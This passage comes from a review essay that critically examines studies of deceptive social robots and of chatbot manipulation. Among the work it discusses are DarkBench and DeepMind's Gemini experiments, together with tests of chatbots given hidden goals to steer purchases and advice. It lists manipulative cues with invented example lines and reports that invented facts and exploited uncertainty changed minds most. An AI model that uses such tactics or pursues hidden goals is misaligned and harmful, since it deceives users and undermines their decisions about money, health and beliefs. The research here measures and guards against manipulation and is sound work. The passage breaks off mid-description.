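The false praise did not improve performance. People who received it answered 5.33 questions correctly on average, compared with 6.6 in the honest group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. Shim and Arkin conclude that the deception reduced frustration and made people more engaged.

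The evidence for this is weak. The researchers compared six ratings, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.8% here. The result for effort is below that threshold at 0.6%, but the results for time pressure (0.9%) and frustration (4.4%) are above it. Lower effort is also an odd sign of engagement, since people who think they are doing well may try less hard. Esposito and colleagues nevertheless conclude that exaggerated praise can increase effort or persistence, which this experiment doesn't support.

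People rated the robot's feedback as more helpful and trustworthy than the screen's, and one participant mentioned "a sense of wanting to please the robot". These reactions could make a robot a good coach, but they could also make its false praise harder to question. For example, a man whose home robot keeps telling him that his memory is fine may put off seeing a doctor.

### A robot that teases

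Some deceptions are meant to be discovered, such as those of Turkish ice-cream sellers, who hold out a cone on a long rod and whisk it away as the customer reaches for it, then hand it over after a few more tricks. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that does the same with an imitation cone. They recruited 91 people and analysed the data from 90. Each person received the cone once directly and once after five tricks, in random order. The tricks included bouncing the cone from side to side and twisting it away from the approaching hand. The researchers didn't mention deception or ice-cream sellers to participants beforehand.

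People found the teasing robot more enjoyable and engaging, and slightly more competent. They also rated it as less reliable, transparent, ethical, well-meaning and safe, and felt less competent themselves. The differences in enjoyment and perceived reliability were both large. The length of the tricks made no clear difference. People who managed to get hold of the cone did not feel safer than those who didn't.

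It is hard to say how much of the lost trust was due to deception, because a robot that keeps pulling an object away is less reliable at handing it over, and people may simply have described what they saw. The same tricks made people enjoy the robot more and trust it less, so a single score for "user experience" would be misleading.

The effect on spending was uncertain. Participants said how much they would pay for an ice cream served by each version of the robot. The amounts did not differ overall, but the group that saw the longest tricks offered an average of $9.87 after the teasing and $4.59 after the direct handover. Kim and colleagues advise caution because the answers varied widely. Participants also did not have to pay, and people may offer less when spending their own money.

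### Why the results are hard to combine

Esposito and colleagues wanted to compare the effects of different deceptions, but they could not combine the results into one estimate (a meta-analysis) because the studies measured outcomes as different as tokens in a game, exercise repetitions and ratings of a smile. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and warn that journals may be less likely to publish experiments in which deception had no effect, which would make deception look more powerful than it is.

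An experiment with a small sample, such as 14 participants, will usually miss a modest effect, and is likely to overestimate the effect's size when the result is significant. Many of the studies took place at universities, whose students are probably younger and more used to technology than the people in a care home or a shop.

Most encounters were also short. A participant who meets a robot for half an hour has little chance to grow fond of it, depend on it or notice a pattern in its lies. Dragan and colleagues saw people adapt within six rounds, so an effect measured once may be a poor guide to how a robot affects someone who lives with it for years. The effect could fade as the person learns to distrust the robot, or grow as they become attached to it.

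The studies can't show whether people in some cultures are easier to deceive. Seven of the 16 come from the United States, seven from Europe, one from Japan and one from South Korea. The studies reported participants' ethnicity too inconsistently for the reviewers to compare cultural groups. Comparing countries wouldn't help either, because each team used its own robot, task and questions. For example, the Japanese participants felt outwitted by a robot that suddenly sped up, while the American students played against one that cheated at rock-paper-scissors. Any difference between the two groups' reactions would most likely be due to the robots' different behavior.

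## Which robot deceptions do people recognise and accept?

People can recognise that a robot is deceiving someone and still approve of the deception. Researchers therefore ask about deceptiveness and approval separately, usually in vignette studies, which don't require them to deceive anyone.

### Three stories about robots

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and four colleagues tried out Danaher's three kinds of deception on 498 people, whom they found through an online research platform. Each person read one of three stories:

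- **Care (external state deception).** Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks her robot assistant when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot tells her that he will be home soon.
- **Cleaning (hidden state deception).** Alex rents a holiday house in an area that has had a string of robberies. A robot housekeeper cleans the house and records video without Alex's knowledge.
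- **Retail (superficial state deception).** A robot in a home goods shop is helping Anita, a fellow worker, to carry a couch. It has no feelings, but it says, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow." Anita tells it to stop and asks somebody else to help.

The researchers first piloted the stories on 345 people, about half of whom read versions with a human deceiver. Only about 30% of those who read the retail story identified the false complaints as the deception, so the researchers revised that story. In the main study, 72% identified the false complaints, 65% the lie and 60% the recording, so some participants may have been rating something else in the story.

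| | Care: false answer | Cleaning: secret recording | Retail: false soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it deceptive | 93 of 169 (55%) | 117 of 161 (73%) | 92 of 166 (55%) |
| Said it was not deceptive | 38 | 12 | 36 |
| Were not sure | 38 | 32 | 38 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62 | 78 | 60 |
| Average approval (−100 to +100) | +23 | −75 | −39 |
| Said nothing could justify it | 10 | 58 | 38 |

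(The three groups add up to 496 people, two fewer than the stated total.)

People found the lie to Maria and the robot's false soreness about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. Individual approval ratings for the lie to Maria typically lay almost 60 points from the average, so many readers must have disapproved of it.

Oddly, 38 people said the robot's answer to Maria was not deceptive, although it was plainly false. Some of them may use "deceptive" only for lies they consider wrong. If so, the yes-or-no question partly measures whether people approve of the answer.

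The researchers also asked, "How would you justify what the robot did?" For the care story, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing Maria's feelings. For the retail story, 44 said that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. The cleaning story mentions the robberies, an obvious excuse for the recording, but only 23 people cited them or another safety reason, and 15 suggested that the recording was a check on the robot's work. The question presumes that a justification exists, so it is more notable that 58 people refused to give one.

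### The kind of deception or the situation?

Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people were reacting to the kind of deception or to the situation. Maria's robot lies to comfort her, the housekeeping robot films a guest, presumably for the owner, and the shop robot's complaints leave another worker to move a heavy couch. Participants may have based their ratings on who benefited or was harmed in each story.

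Other versions of the stories might well have reversed the ranking. Many readers might accept a robot that secretly filmed Maria to detect falls, and condemn one that told Alex there had been no robberies nearby. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to write all three kinds of deception into each of the three settings, for nine stories in total. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a similar design.

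### Who else do people call deceptive?

Rosero and colleagues asked the 161 people who read the cleaning story whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. Of these, 111 named the owner or manager of the house, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. They write in their abstract that people traced this deception more to the designers than to the robot, but far more people named the owner than the designers.

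In the care and retail stories, about three-quarters of readers called only the robot deceptive. Many of them knew that people program robots. Of the readers who mentioned this about the shop robot, 62% still didn't call anyone else deceptive.

Kneer (2021) ran an experiment comparing how people judge a lying robot and a lying human. People were as willing to call the robot's statement a lie as the human's, they attributed an intention to deceive to the robot, and they blamed it about as much as the human. Most philosophers consider it absurd to blame a robot. Kneer warns that blame may shift to machines from the people who own, use or design them.

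*Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (University of Washington, 2012) reports that some students held the robot Robovie responsible for their lost prize. Robovie seemed to act on its own, and the students could not see the researcher who was controlling it from another room.

A firm might benefit from the same confusion. Rosero and colleagues cite work by Gratch and Fast in which students received harsh feedback while studying for an exam. The students put less blame on an AI agent they thought someone had programmed in advance than on an avatar they believed a person was operating live. Alex's case suggests a limit to this, because most readers held someone other than the robot responsible when that person had an obvious use for the video.

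### Pills, swimming and a board game

*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Cruz, Chen and colleagues, reports three online surveys, conducted in the United States in early 2023, about deception meant to help a learner. Each had 100 participants, and the researchers analysed 86, 82 and 78 responses respectively. The deceiver was a human in the first survey and a robot in the second, and the third added videos of the robot.

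In one risky situation, an instructor falsely praises a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills. In the other, a swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, but doesn't intend to. The low-risk situation was a game of Connect 4 in which the deceiver lets a child or a 70-year-old win, or overlooks their cheating. The table gives the share of answers that accepted deception.

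| Survey | Pills, older adult | Swimming, child | Game, older adult | Game, child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human deceiver, text | 24% | 29% | 62% | 71% |
| Robot deceiver, text | 14% | 18% | 60% | 51% |
| Robot deceiver, text and video | 23% | 33% (text only) | 52% | 51% |

These percentages count answers, not people. The 86 people in the first survey gave 613 answers about pills, and the researchers' statistical tests treated these answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The opposition to deception in the risky situations is too strong for this to matter much, but the narrower majorities for the game are less certain.

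People who ruled out false praise for pill sorting mostly said a mistake could be fatal. For swimming, they also worried that the child would stop trusting teachers or robots. People who supported letting someone win the game said it was fun and harmless. Opponents thought a child must learn to lose, and some found it patronising to let a 70-year-old win.

Cruz and colleagues conclude that both risk and age affect what people accept, but they warn against comparing their scenarios directly. This warning weakens the conclusion about age more than the one about risk. When the learner was calm and doing well, more people accepted deceiving the child than the older adult, but the scenarios differed in more than age. The child was swimming, and the swimming teacher lies once and is found out immediately. The older adult was sorting pills, and the pill instructor may lie repeatedly without the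 learner noticing. The game was the same for both ages, and only one of its nine comparisons met the researchers' own threshold for significance. In that comparison, people were more willing to let a robot deceive the older adult.

They also conclude that people judge a robot's deception much like a human's. Their figures don't entirely support this. Letting a child win was acceptable in 71% of answers when an adult did it, but in only 51% when a robot did.

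People tolerate a lie to Maria but not false praise for someone sorting pills, although both lies are kind, probably because the pill sorter can act on the truth. If he learns that he has put two tablets in the wrong box, he can correct the mistake, whereas Maria would grieve, forget and ask again. By this reasoning, the false praise that Shim and Arkin tested on older adults would be hard to defend outside a laboratory, even though it made the task feel easier.

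### A robot that is pleased to meet you

The people in these surveys judged robots they had never met. In *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception* (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021), 92 people exercised with a humanoid robot called Pepper before giving their opinions. In the goodwill version, Pepper said it was pleased to meet them and excited to work with them. In the similarity version, it claimed to share all their preferences, such as whether to exercise alone or in company. In the control version, it made neutral conversation of the same length.

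Afterwards the researchers explained why such behaviour might count as deceptive, and asked participants whether it was deceptive and whether it was acceptable. Only 3 of the 52 people in the goodwill and similarity groups called it deceptive and unacceptable. Most of the others said it wasn't deceptive, or that it was deceptive but acceptable. Many reasoned that Pepper was obviously a machine following its program, or that it only did what a human trainer would do. One pointed out that therapists also ask how people are, whether or not they want to see them.

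The explanation may have suggested the idea of deception to people. Even in the control group, 9 of 24 people called the robot deceptive but acceptable, although it had not claimed to have goodwill or shared tastes.

Some people objected that Pepper commented on their exercises as though it were watching closely, when it couldn't tell whether they were doing them properly. The researchers hadn't expected this objection. One person complained that the robot was friendly but never told them they had done an exercise wrong. This seems a more serious complaint than one about insincere small talk, because a false impression of competence can lead to an injury.

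In a second study, 121 people watched videos of Pepper coaching an actor who played a patient with arthritis. One version professed feelings, as before. A more candid version mentioned that it had been built and programmed, and said the patient's therapist would be impressed rather than claiming to be impressed itself. A third version had no social talk. The great majority said that none of the three was deceptive. The version that professed feelings was the most popular, with 60 people preferring to work with it, but some chose the candid one because it seemed more honest.

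Winkle and colleagues suggest that people dismiss deception more easily when they watch it than when they experience it, and recommend testing robots in person. That may be right, but the two studies also asked different questions. People who had met Pepper could call it deceptive and say that the deception was acceptable. People who watched the videos could only say which robots, if any, were deceptive, so anyone who thought the deception harmless may have chosen "none".

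### Do lay people agree with the philosophers?

Danaher also judges hidden state deception most harshly, because he sees it as the betrayal of a close relationship. That reason doesn't fit the case of Alex, who is only a guest for a few days. Invasion of privacy is a simpler explanation for the disapproval.

Most readers seem to disagree with Danaher on superficial states, since 55% called the robot's soreness deceptive. However, the story they read stated outright that the robot can't have feelings. Danaher argues that people have only a robot's behaviour to go by, so a story that settles the question in advance can't test his view. People in the pilot were less likely to call complaints deceptive when they came from a robot (17 of 55) than from a human (35 of 55). They were more likely to call the lie to Maria deceptive when a robot told it (40 of 56) than when a human did (23 of 55).

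Rosero and colleagues expected more people to be unsure about the sore robot than about the others, because philosophers disagree about such cases, but the numbers were almost the same. This doesn't show that the public finds the question easy, since readers were divided, with 92 saying yes and 36 saying no. Philosophers who disagree may also each be quite sure of their answer.

Lay people's views seem closest to those of Sharkey and Sharkey, who first ask whether somebody was deceived and then judge the deception by its effects. Most lay readers of the cleaning story also thought of the owner, a party that Shim and Arkin's classification leaves out.

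### Judging someone else's robot

Vignette readers are not deceived themselves, because they are told the facts. Here, the researchers told them that Maria's husband was dead and that the housekeeper was recording, which Maria and Alex didn't know. The 73% of readers who called the recording deceptive did so after learning about it, so the figure doesn't measure how many of them would have noticed the camera.

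Disapproving of a deception may not protect people from it, even when they have been informed. Rosero and colleagues mention Roomba vacuum cleaners that took pictures of people at home, including on the toilet, while the manufacturer was testing new software. The pictures later leaked to social media groups. According to the company, the people had agreed to the recording in their user agreements, though many of them would probably have condemned Alex's housekeeper.

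One person who exercised with Pepper knew that it didn't care, but said that its concern "did kind of feel genuine", which is an example of what Sætra calls partial deception. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* adds that people don't always suspend disbelief willingly, and are often unaware of how social AI affects them. If so, a questionnaire will miss part of the effect. For example, people did more exercises with the friendly versions of Pepper, and someone who did extra repetitions to please it could still sincerely answer that it was "not deceptive".

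People who experience a deception can also have mixed reactions to it. Participants rated the ice-cream robot as far more deceptive when it teased them than when it simply handed over the cone, but they enjoyed it more. Kim and colleagues also found that the teasing had a much smaller effect on how ethical the robot seemed than on how reliable it seemed.

Surveys like these are still useful for deciding what robots should be allowed to do, since people can have good reasons to forbid a practice they have never experienced. But most participants were not in the position they were judging. Those in Cruz and colleagues' surveys were about 40 on average, and were asked what a 70-year-old or a child should be told. Winkle and colleagues tested no vulnerable adults, and note that their results may not apply to this group.

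## How is manipulation by chatbots measured, and does it work equally well for money and health?

Chatbots leave a written record of all their messages, so researchers can count the manipulative ones without asking for anyone's opinion. Researchers have to do more work to find out whether those messages change what people believe or do.

Researchers test for manipulation by sending a chatbot prepared prompts and grading its replies, having another AI model play the user, or recruiting people to talk with it. The first two methods can measure only how often the chatbot uses manipulative cues, whereas experiments with people can also measure how effectively it changes their beliefs or actions.

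### Grading replies to prepared prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts that lets researchers compare models. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built one for dark patterns, called *DarkBench*. They wrote some prompts by hand to tempt models into six kinds of behaviour, had language models write more, and then checked them. Fourteen models each answered the 660 prompts once, and three AI models graded the 9,240 answers.

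| Behaviour | What the graders looked for | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Encouraging a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Implying that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the products of the company that made the model | 29% |
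| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views dishonestly | 13% |

The 48% average comes from prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't show how often chatbots manipulate people in everyday replies. The harmful generation category also includes dangerous content that the user asked for, such as advice on committing a crime, which is a safety problem but hardly manipulates the user. A model with a low average can also do badly in one category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, at 30%, but it changed the meaning of texts in 84% of the sneaking tests, which is worse than the typical model.

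All three graders were among the 14 models tested. The Gemini grader was more lenient about brand bias in Gemini models than the other two were. Using several graders makes such favouritism easier to spot, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that all of them make.

Kran and colleagues also write that companies explicitly designed some models to favour their own products. The models' replies alone can't show this, because a model might also praise its maker if its training data happened to contain a lot of the maker's publicity.

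Benchmarks are cheap, put nobody at risk, and let a developer repeat the same test after every update. However, DarkBench tests models without the private instructions that a shop or a companion app would add, and it grades single replies instead of conversations. Its 14 models are also several generations old. A later benchmark, *DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), covers longer exchanges. It tests models in 150 scenarios from five areas of life, including the economy and healthcare, and varies whether the model faces no pressure, a reward or a threat. Deception increased when the conversation kept reinforcing it.

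### Letting another model play the user

Simulated users let researchers test chatbots in thousands of conversations without harming anyone. In *OpenDeception*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used language models to role-play conversations based on 50 real cases of deception. They trained one program to infer from a chatbot's reasoning whether it intends to deceive, and another to estimate how readily a user would trust its replies. For most of the 14 models they tested, over 90% of the conversations in which the chatbot pursued a goal showed deceptive intent. The second program is useful for finding risky replies, but it predicts trust rather than measuring it in real people.

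Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro shows that simulated conversations can differ greatly from real ones. Akbulut and colleagues ran the same kind of debate about public policy with real people and with simulated users. The simulated users had four personalities, which combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance to advice. When the researchers told Gemini to manipulate, it used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users but only 30.3% of its replies to people. When they gave it only a goal, the rates were 22.3% with simulated users and 8.8% with people.

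Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated users probably behaved differently from real ones. They also gave the chatbot more aggressive instructions in the simulations than would have been ethical with people, which might explain part of the gap. With both methods, instructing the chatbot to manipulate produced more cues, but the simulations would have been a poor guide to how often people encounter them.

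### The DeepMind experiments

The DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, with separate experiments on public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. The team tested its own company's model, but it has released the materials so that others can repeat the work.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate.** The chatbot had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
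- **Given only a goal.** The chatbot had the same hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues. The researchers told it not to deceive the person or invent misinformation.
- **Cards.** The person read information cards that favoured one side, without any chatbot.

People gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read the cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the chatbot, and gave their opinion again. Finally, they had two chances to act on their opinion, one of which cost money.

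In the policy experiments, people discussed a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. They could then sign a petition that matched their final opinion and donate some of their bonus payment to a campaign group.

In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to discuss the plan with a professional adviser, and they could stake a real bonus on the plan. American participants staked up to $1, which could double, stay the same or fall by half.

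In the health experiments, participants chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One worked better but had more side effects or less certain ones. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other took at least an hour and had few side effects. Participants could ask to consult a health adviser and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

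The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

The study measured changes in belief in two ways, depending on each participant's first answer. If participants were neutral or already leaned toward the position the chatbot or cards argued for, the researchers checked whether their belief grew stronger. It had to move at least halfway to the end of the scale to count, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. If participants leaned the other way, the researchers checked whether they changed sides. A move from 49 to 51 was enough for that, so the two measures should not be compared directly.

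### How often did the chatbot use manipulative cues?

The researchers looked for eight cues, which they chose after consulting outside experts. The invented examples below show a chatbot promoting facial recognition.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "If you oppose this, you're letting down every missing child." |
| Appeal to fear | "Without these cameras, no street will be safe." |
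| Othering and maligning | "The only people who object are criminals." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "You can't believe what the newspapers write about this." |
| Doubt in one's perception | "I don't think you remember that arrest correctly." |
| False promise | "Sign, and burglaries in your street will stop." |
| Social conformity pressure | "All your neighbours support it." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "It will be too late if you don't decide tonight." |

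As in the comparison with simulated users, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. The second figure matters more for ordinary products, because a shop that tells its chatbot only to promote a kettle might still get some manipulation. In both conditions, the most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

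These rates come only from the policy experiments, because the researchers hadn't checked that their counting method worked for the other topics. The study therefore doesn't show how often the chatbot manipulated people about money or health.

The list also has important gaps. It omits flattery and invented statistics, so a chatbot could use both and still get a perfect score.

### Can an AI judge recognise manipulation?

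An AI model did the counting. To test this judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of people on two sets of examples.

The first set contained clear cases labelled by university experts on manipulation and persuasion. The judge was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the real cues, and 92.8% of the cues it reported were real. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless examples.

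The second set contained difficult cases that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Here the judge agreed with two human raters only 57.3% of the time, and they confirmed 69.9% of the cues it reported. The judge wasn't necessarily wrong when it differed from the raters, because experts who looked at a small sample of these cases agreed more with the judge than with the lay raters. But even the experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Klenk's doubts about recognising manipulation from text alone seem well founded, since "Think of your children" may be an appeal to guilt or a relevant consideration.

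Errors by the judge would affect the lower rate most. If it wrongly flagged even 4 in every 100 harmless replies, nearly half of the 8.8% could be false alarms. In simulated conversations where the chatbot simply helped a user to decide, the judge found cues in just 1.9% of replies, which suggests that false alarms are less common than that. However, replies that argue for one side probably cause more false alarms than balanced ones.

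### Results for policy, money and health

The table gives the percentage of people who showed each change. Each cell lists figures for the chatbot told to manipulate, the chatbot given only a goal, and the cards, in that order. The figures combine the three countries, although results differed by country.

| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief grew stronger | 56 / 55 / 47 | 49 / 42 / 17 | 59 / 50 / 58 |
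| Changed sides | 49 / 46 / 31 | 65 / 62 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 46 |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 40 / 39 / 34 | 20 / 19 / 17 | 21 / 21 / 20 |
| Spent or staked bonus money | 15 / 15 / 12 | 62 / 60 / 52 | 11 / 10 / 10 |

For finance, both chatbots changed significantly more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake their bonus. For policy, they changed more beliefs and won more signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. For health, the chatbot told to manipulate got more people to change sides than the cards did, while the chatbot given only a goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Neither chatbot clearly affected what people did about their health.

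Akbulut and colleagues report these comparisons as odds ratios, which can make the differences look larger than the percentages do. After talking to the manipulative chatbot about finance, 316 of 644 people strengthened their belief and 328 didn't, giving odds of 316/328, or 0.96. After reading the cards, 99 of 588 did and 489 didn't, giving odds of 99/489, or 0.20. Dividing 0.96 by 0.20 gives an odds ratio of about 4.8. As percentages, 49% of the chatbot group and 17% of the card group strengthened their belief, so people who talked to the chatbot were about 2.9 times as likely to do so, not 4.8 times.

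### Why did the chatbot do worse on health?

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's own summary of the study, King (2026) writes that the AI was "least effective at harmfully manipulating participants on health-related topics". Yet beliefs grew stronger in 59% of the relevant people after the manipulative health chat, compared with 49% after the finance chat. The odds ratio for health is only 1.04 because the cards strengthened beliefs almost as often as the chatbot did, so the result doesn't mean that people are hard to influence about their health.

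The health cards may have been unusually persuasive. The researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, with titles such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" The finance cards contained analysts' views, and the policy cards summarised opinions supposedly taken from search results. Many people may find a stranger's story about falling asleep more convincing than an analyst's remarks on diversification. The researchers could test this by using the same kind of card for all three topics.

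People also rated the chatbot lower when it talked about health. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who talked to the version given only a goal rated its knowledge 2.8 in the health experiments and 4.1 in the finance ones. They also found it less helpful and more repetitive when the topic was health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training makes it cautious about health, so it sticks closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the weak result may reflect one company's safeguards more than people's resistance to health advice, and a chatbot without such safeguards might have a stronger effect.

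The finance result may have a fairly innocent explanation. Investment funds are complicated, and people could ask the chatbot questions, which they couldn't do with a card. Some may have become more confident because they understood the choice better, even though the chatbot told them only one side.

In this study, talking to the chatbot added a lot to the effect of one set of slanted cards about money and very little to the effect of another set about health. This doesn't establish that people are more easily manipulated about money than about health.

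### Does the study measure manipulation or persuasion?

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because manipulative cues, ordinary arguments, or both may have changed a person's belief. Even when instructed to manipulate, the chatbot used none of the eight cues in almost 70% of its replies about policy.

Comparing the two chatbots comes closest to testing manipulation itself. If cues changed people's minds, the chatbot that used over three times as many cues should have changed many more minds. In the policy experiments, it did no better on any of the four measures. Across all three subjects, the two chatbots differed significantly in 3 of 12 comparisons: strengthening beliefs about finance, and both belief measures for health.

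Those three results suggest that instructions to manipulate sometimes help, but not necessarily because of the cues. The chatbot told to manipulate seemed more knowledgeable about health than the other one (3.3 versus 2.8) and less repetitive, so it may have succeeded because it was more pleasant to talk to.

The researchers also checked whether particular cues in the policy conversations were correlated with changes of belief. People were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. None of the cues was significantly correlated with what people did afterwards.

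A chatbot might turn to guilt and fear when a user is already resisting, so these correlations don't show that the tactics backfire. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the cues used in each conversation.

The tests also leave out real harm, which the researchers couldn't ethically cause. None of the funds or supplements was a bad choice for everyone, so a person who changed her mind may have been no worse off. King adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind nevertheless uses such tests to check whether new models are manipulative enough that they could cause severe harm. A poor result would be a good reason to investigate a model further, but a good result is weaker evidence that the model is safe, particularly if it charms people or makes things up.

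### Invented evidence against honest arguments

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of deception, because their control group read honest arguments. They first collected 3,360 deceptive arguments written by four families of language models and sorted the tricks into eight strategies. These included inventing facts or presenting them selectively, misusing authority, appealing to emotion, and "uncertainty exploitation", or keeping a claim vague and challenging opponents to disprove it.

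They then recruited 634 people online and assigned them at random to ten groups. After attention checks, 602 people remained, about 60 in each group. Eight groups each read arguments that used one strategy, a ninth read arguments that combined three, and the control group read arguments based only on facts. Everyone read ten arguments of 250 to 300 words, on subjects such as self-driving cars and laboratory-grown meat, and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after reading. Half the arguments supported the reader's original view and half opposed it.

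When the arguments opposed the reader's view, only two strategies changed opinions significantly more than honest arguments did. Invented or selected facts moved readers in the intended direction 69.7% of the time, and exploiting uncertainty did so 57.3% of the time. The figure for misused authority was 39.7%. Emotional manipulation was not clearly more effective than honest arguments.

Arguments that supported what readers already believed were less successful. Invented facts, for example, moved only 35.2% of those readers. Yeo and colleagues conclude that deception is most powerful when it overturns existing beliefs. However, someone who already rates a claim 6 out of 7 can move up only one point but down five, so the scale accounts for some of the difference.

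False evidence was the most effective strategy in this study, but it isn't among DeepMind's eight cues. Appeals to guilt and fear make up much of what DeepMind's judge counts. The two studies don't establish which list is better, because one used conversations and the other single messages, and guilt trips may work only within a relationship. But a benchmark or judge that doesn't check for invented facts could miss the most serious problem.

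Checking the facts may not be enough to protect readers, because some seem to accept the overall story even when they reject its details. In follow-up interviews with ten people, one reader thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but still found the argument plausible without it. Another, who strongly opposed a ban on petrol cars, doubted the figures but still moved from 6 to a neutral 4 after reading them.

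### When one choice is clearly worse

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people choices with a right answer. Participants imagined either making three purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and clothes from an online shop) or dealing with three emotional problems (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work).

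Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For a shopper, the harmful options might be a product that probably didn't exist, one over her budget, or one with a low price but an expensive subscription. Someone who had quarrelled with a friend might avoid the problem, vent her anger or blame herself.

Participants rated the four options, talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One version was designed to help them. The second was designed to promote one of the harmful options without revealing this goal, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. All three had the results of the participant's personality test.

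| Share of decisions or people | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
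| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The figures in the first row come from the paper's abstract, but its results section gives 28.3% for the helpful chatbot and 61.4% for the one with a hidden goal. The results section is probably right, because its figures match the effect size that Sabour and colleagues calculated. In both sets of figures, the chatbot with a hidden goal did considerable harm.

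Comparing two chatbots is a better test of a hidden goal than comparing a chatbot with cards, since everyone had a conversation. It still doesn't separate the effect of the goal from that of the methods, because the chatbot with a hidden goal was free to use any arguments, omissions or falsehoods. The added tactics made people more suspicious about purchases but didn't lead more of them to a harmful option, perhaps because the chatbot was already using similar tactics.

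The chatbot with the list of tactics tried to make people feel good much more often than it tried to make them feel guilty. It appealed to pleasant feelings in 29.8% of its replies about purchases and 45.8% of those about emotional problems, and to guilt in 2.4% and 5.1%. DeepMind's judge would have flagged the appeals to guilt but not those to pleasant feelings. Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful, including 86.8% of those who discussed purchases with the one that had a hidden goal. Nobody asked participants directly about hidden motives, so more of them may have been suspicious than said so.

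Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, because they switched to harmful options more often there. But this was also true of people who talked to the helpful chatbot, perhaps because the bad products were harder to recognise than the bad advice about a quarrel. Compared with the helpful chatbot, the hidden goal raised harmful choices by 26 or 33 percentage points for purchases and by 29 or 30 for emotional problems, depending on which figures are used. The researchers' own measure of effect size is 0.68 in both cases, so the hidden goal seems to have had about the same effect on both kinds of decision.

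This study also does not compare money with health. It classed the weight-loss medicine as a purchase, although choosing the wrong one could affect someone's health, and the emotional problems did not involve medical treatment. The participants also had no money or friendships of their own at stake, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness.

A newer experiment also tested investment choices, this time with some options that were objectively worse than others. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), the economists Greubel, Guhling and Herweg found that biased AI advice can mislead even people who would have made excellent decisions on their own. Herweg argues that telling customers an adviser is an AI isn't enough, because they also need to know whose interests it serves. Many of Sabour and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI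 but thought it was helping them, so they would have needed that information.

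## Can a shopping chatbot steer a purchase unnoticed?

Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment only imagined buying something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book that they expected to receive, and secretly promoted some of the books.

### A bookshop with random sponsors

The Princeton University researchers stocked their shop with 5,495 real Kindle titles from two online lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. The books cost $7.40 on average and never more than $10. All participants lived in the US, spoke English as their first language and regularly read e-books.

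A computer randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", though no publisher had paid. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people would have chosen one about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect.

There were five conditions:

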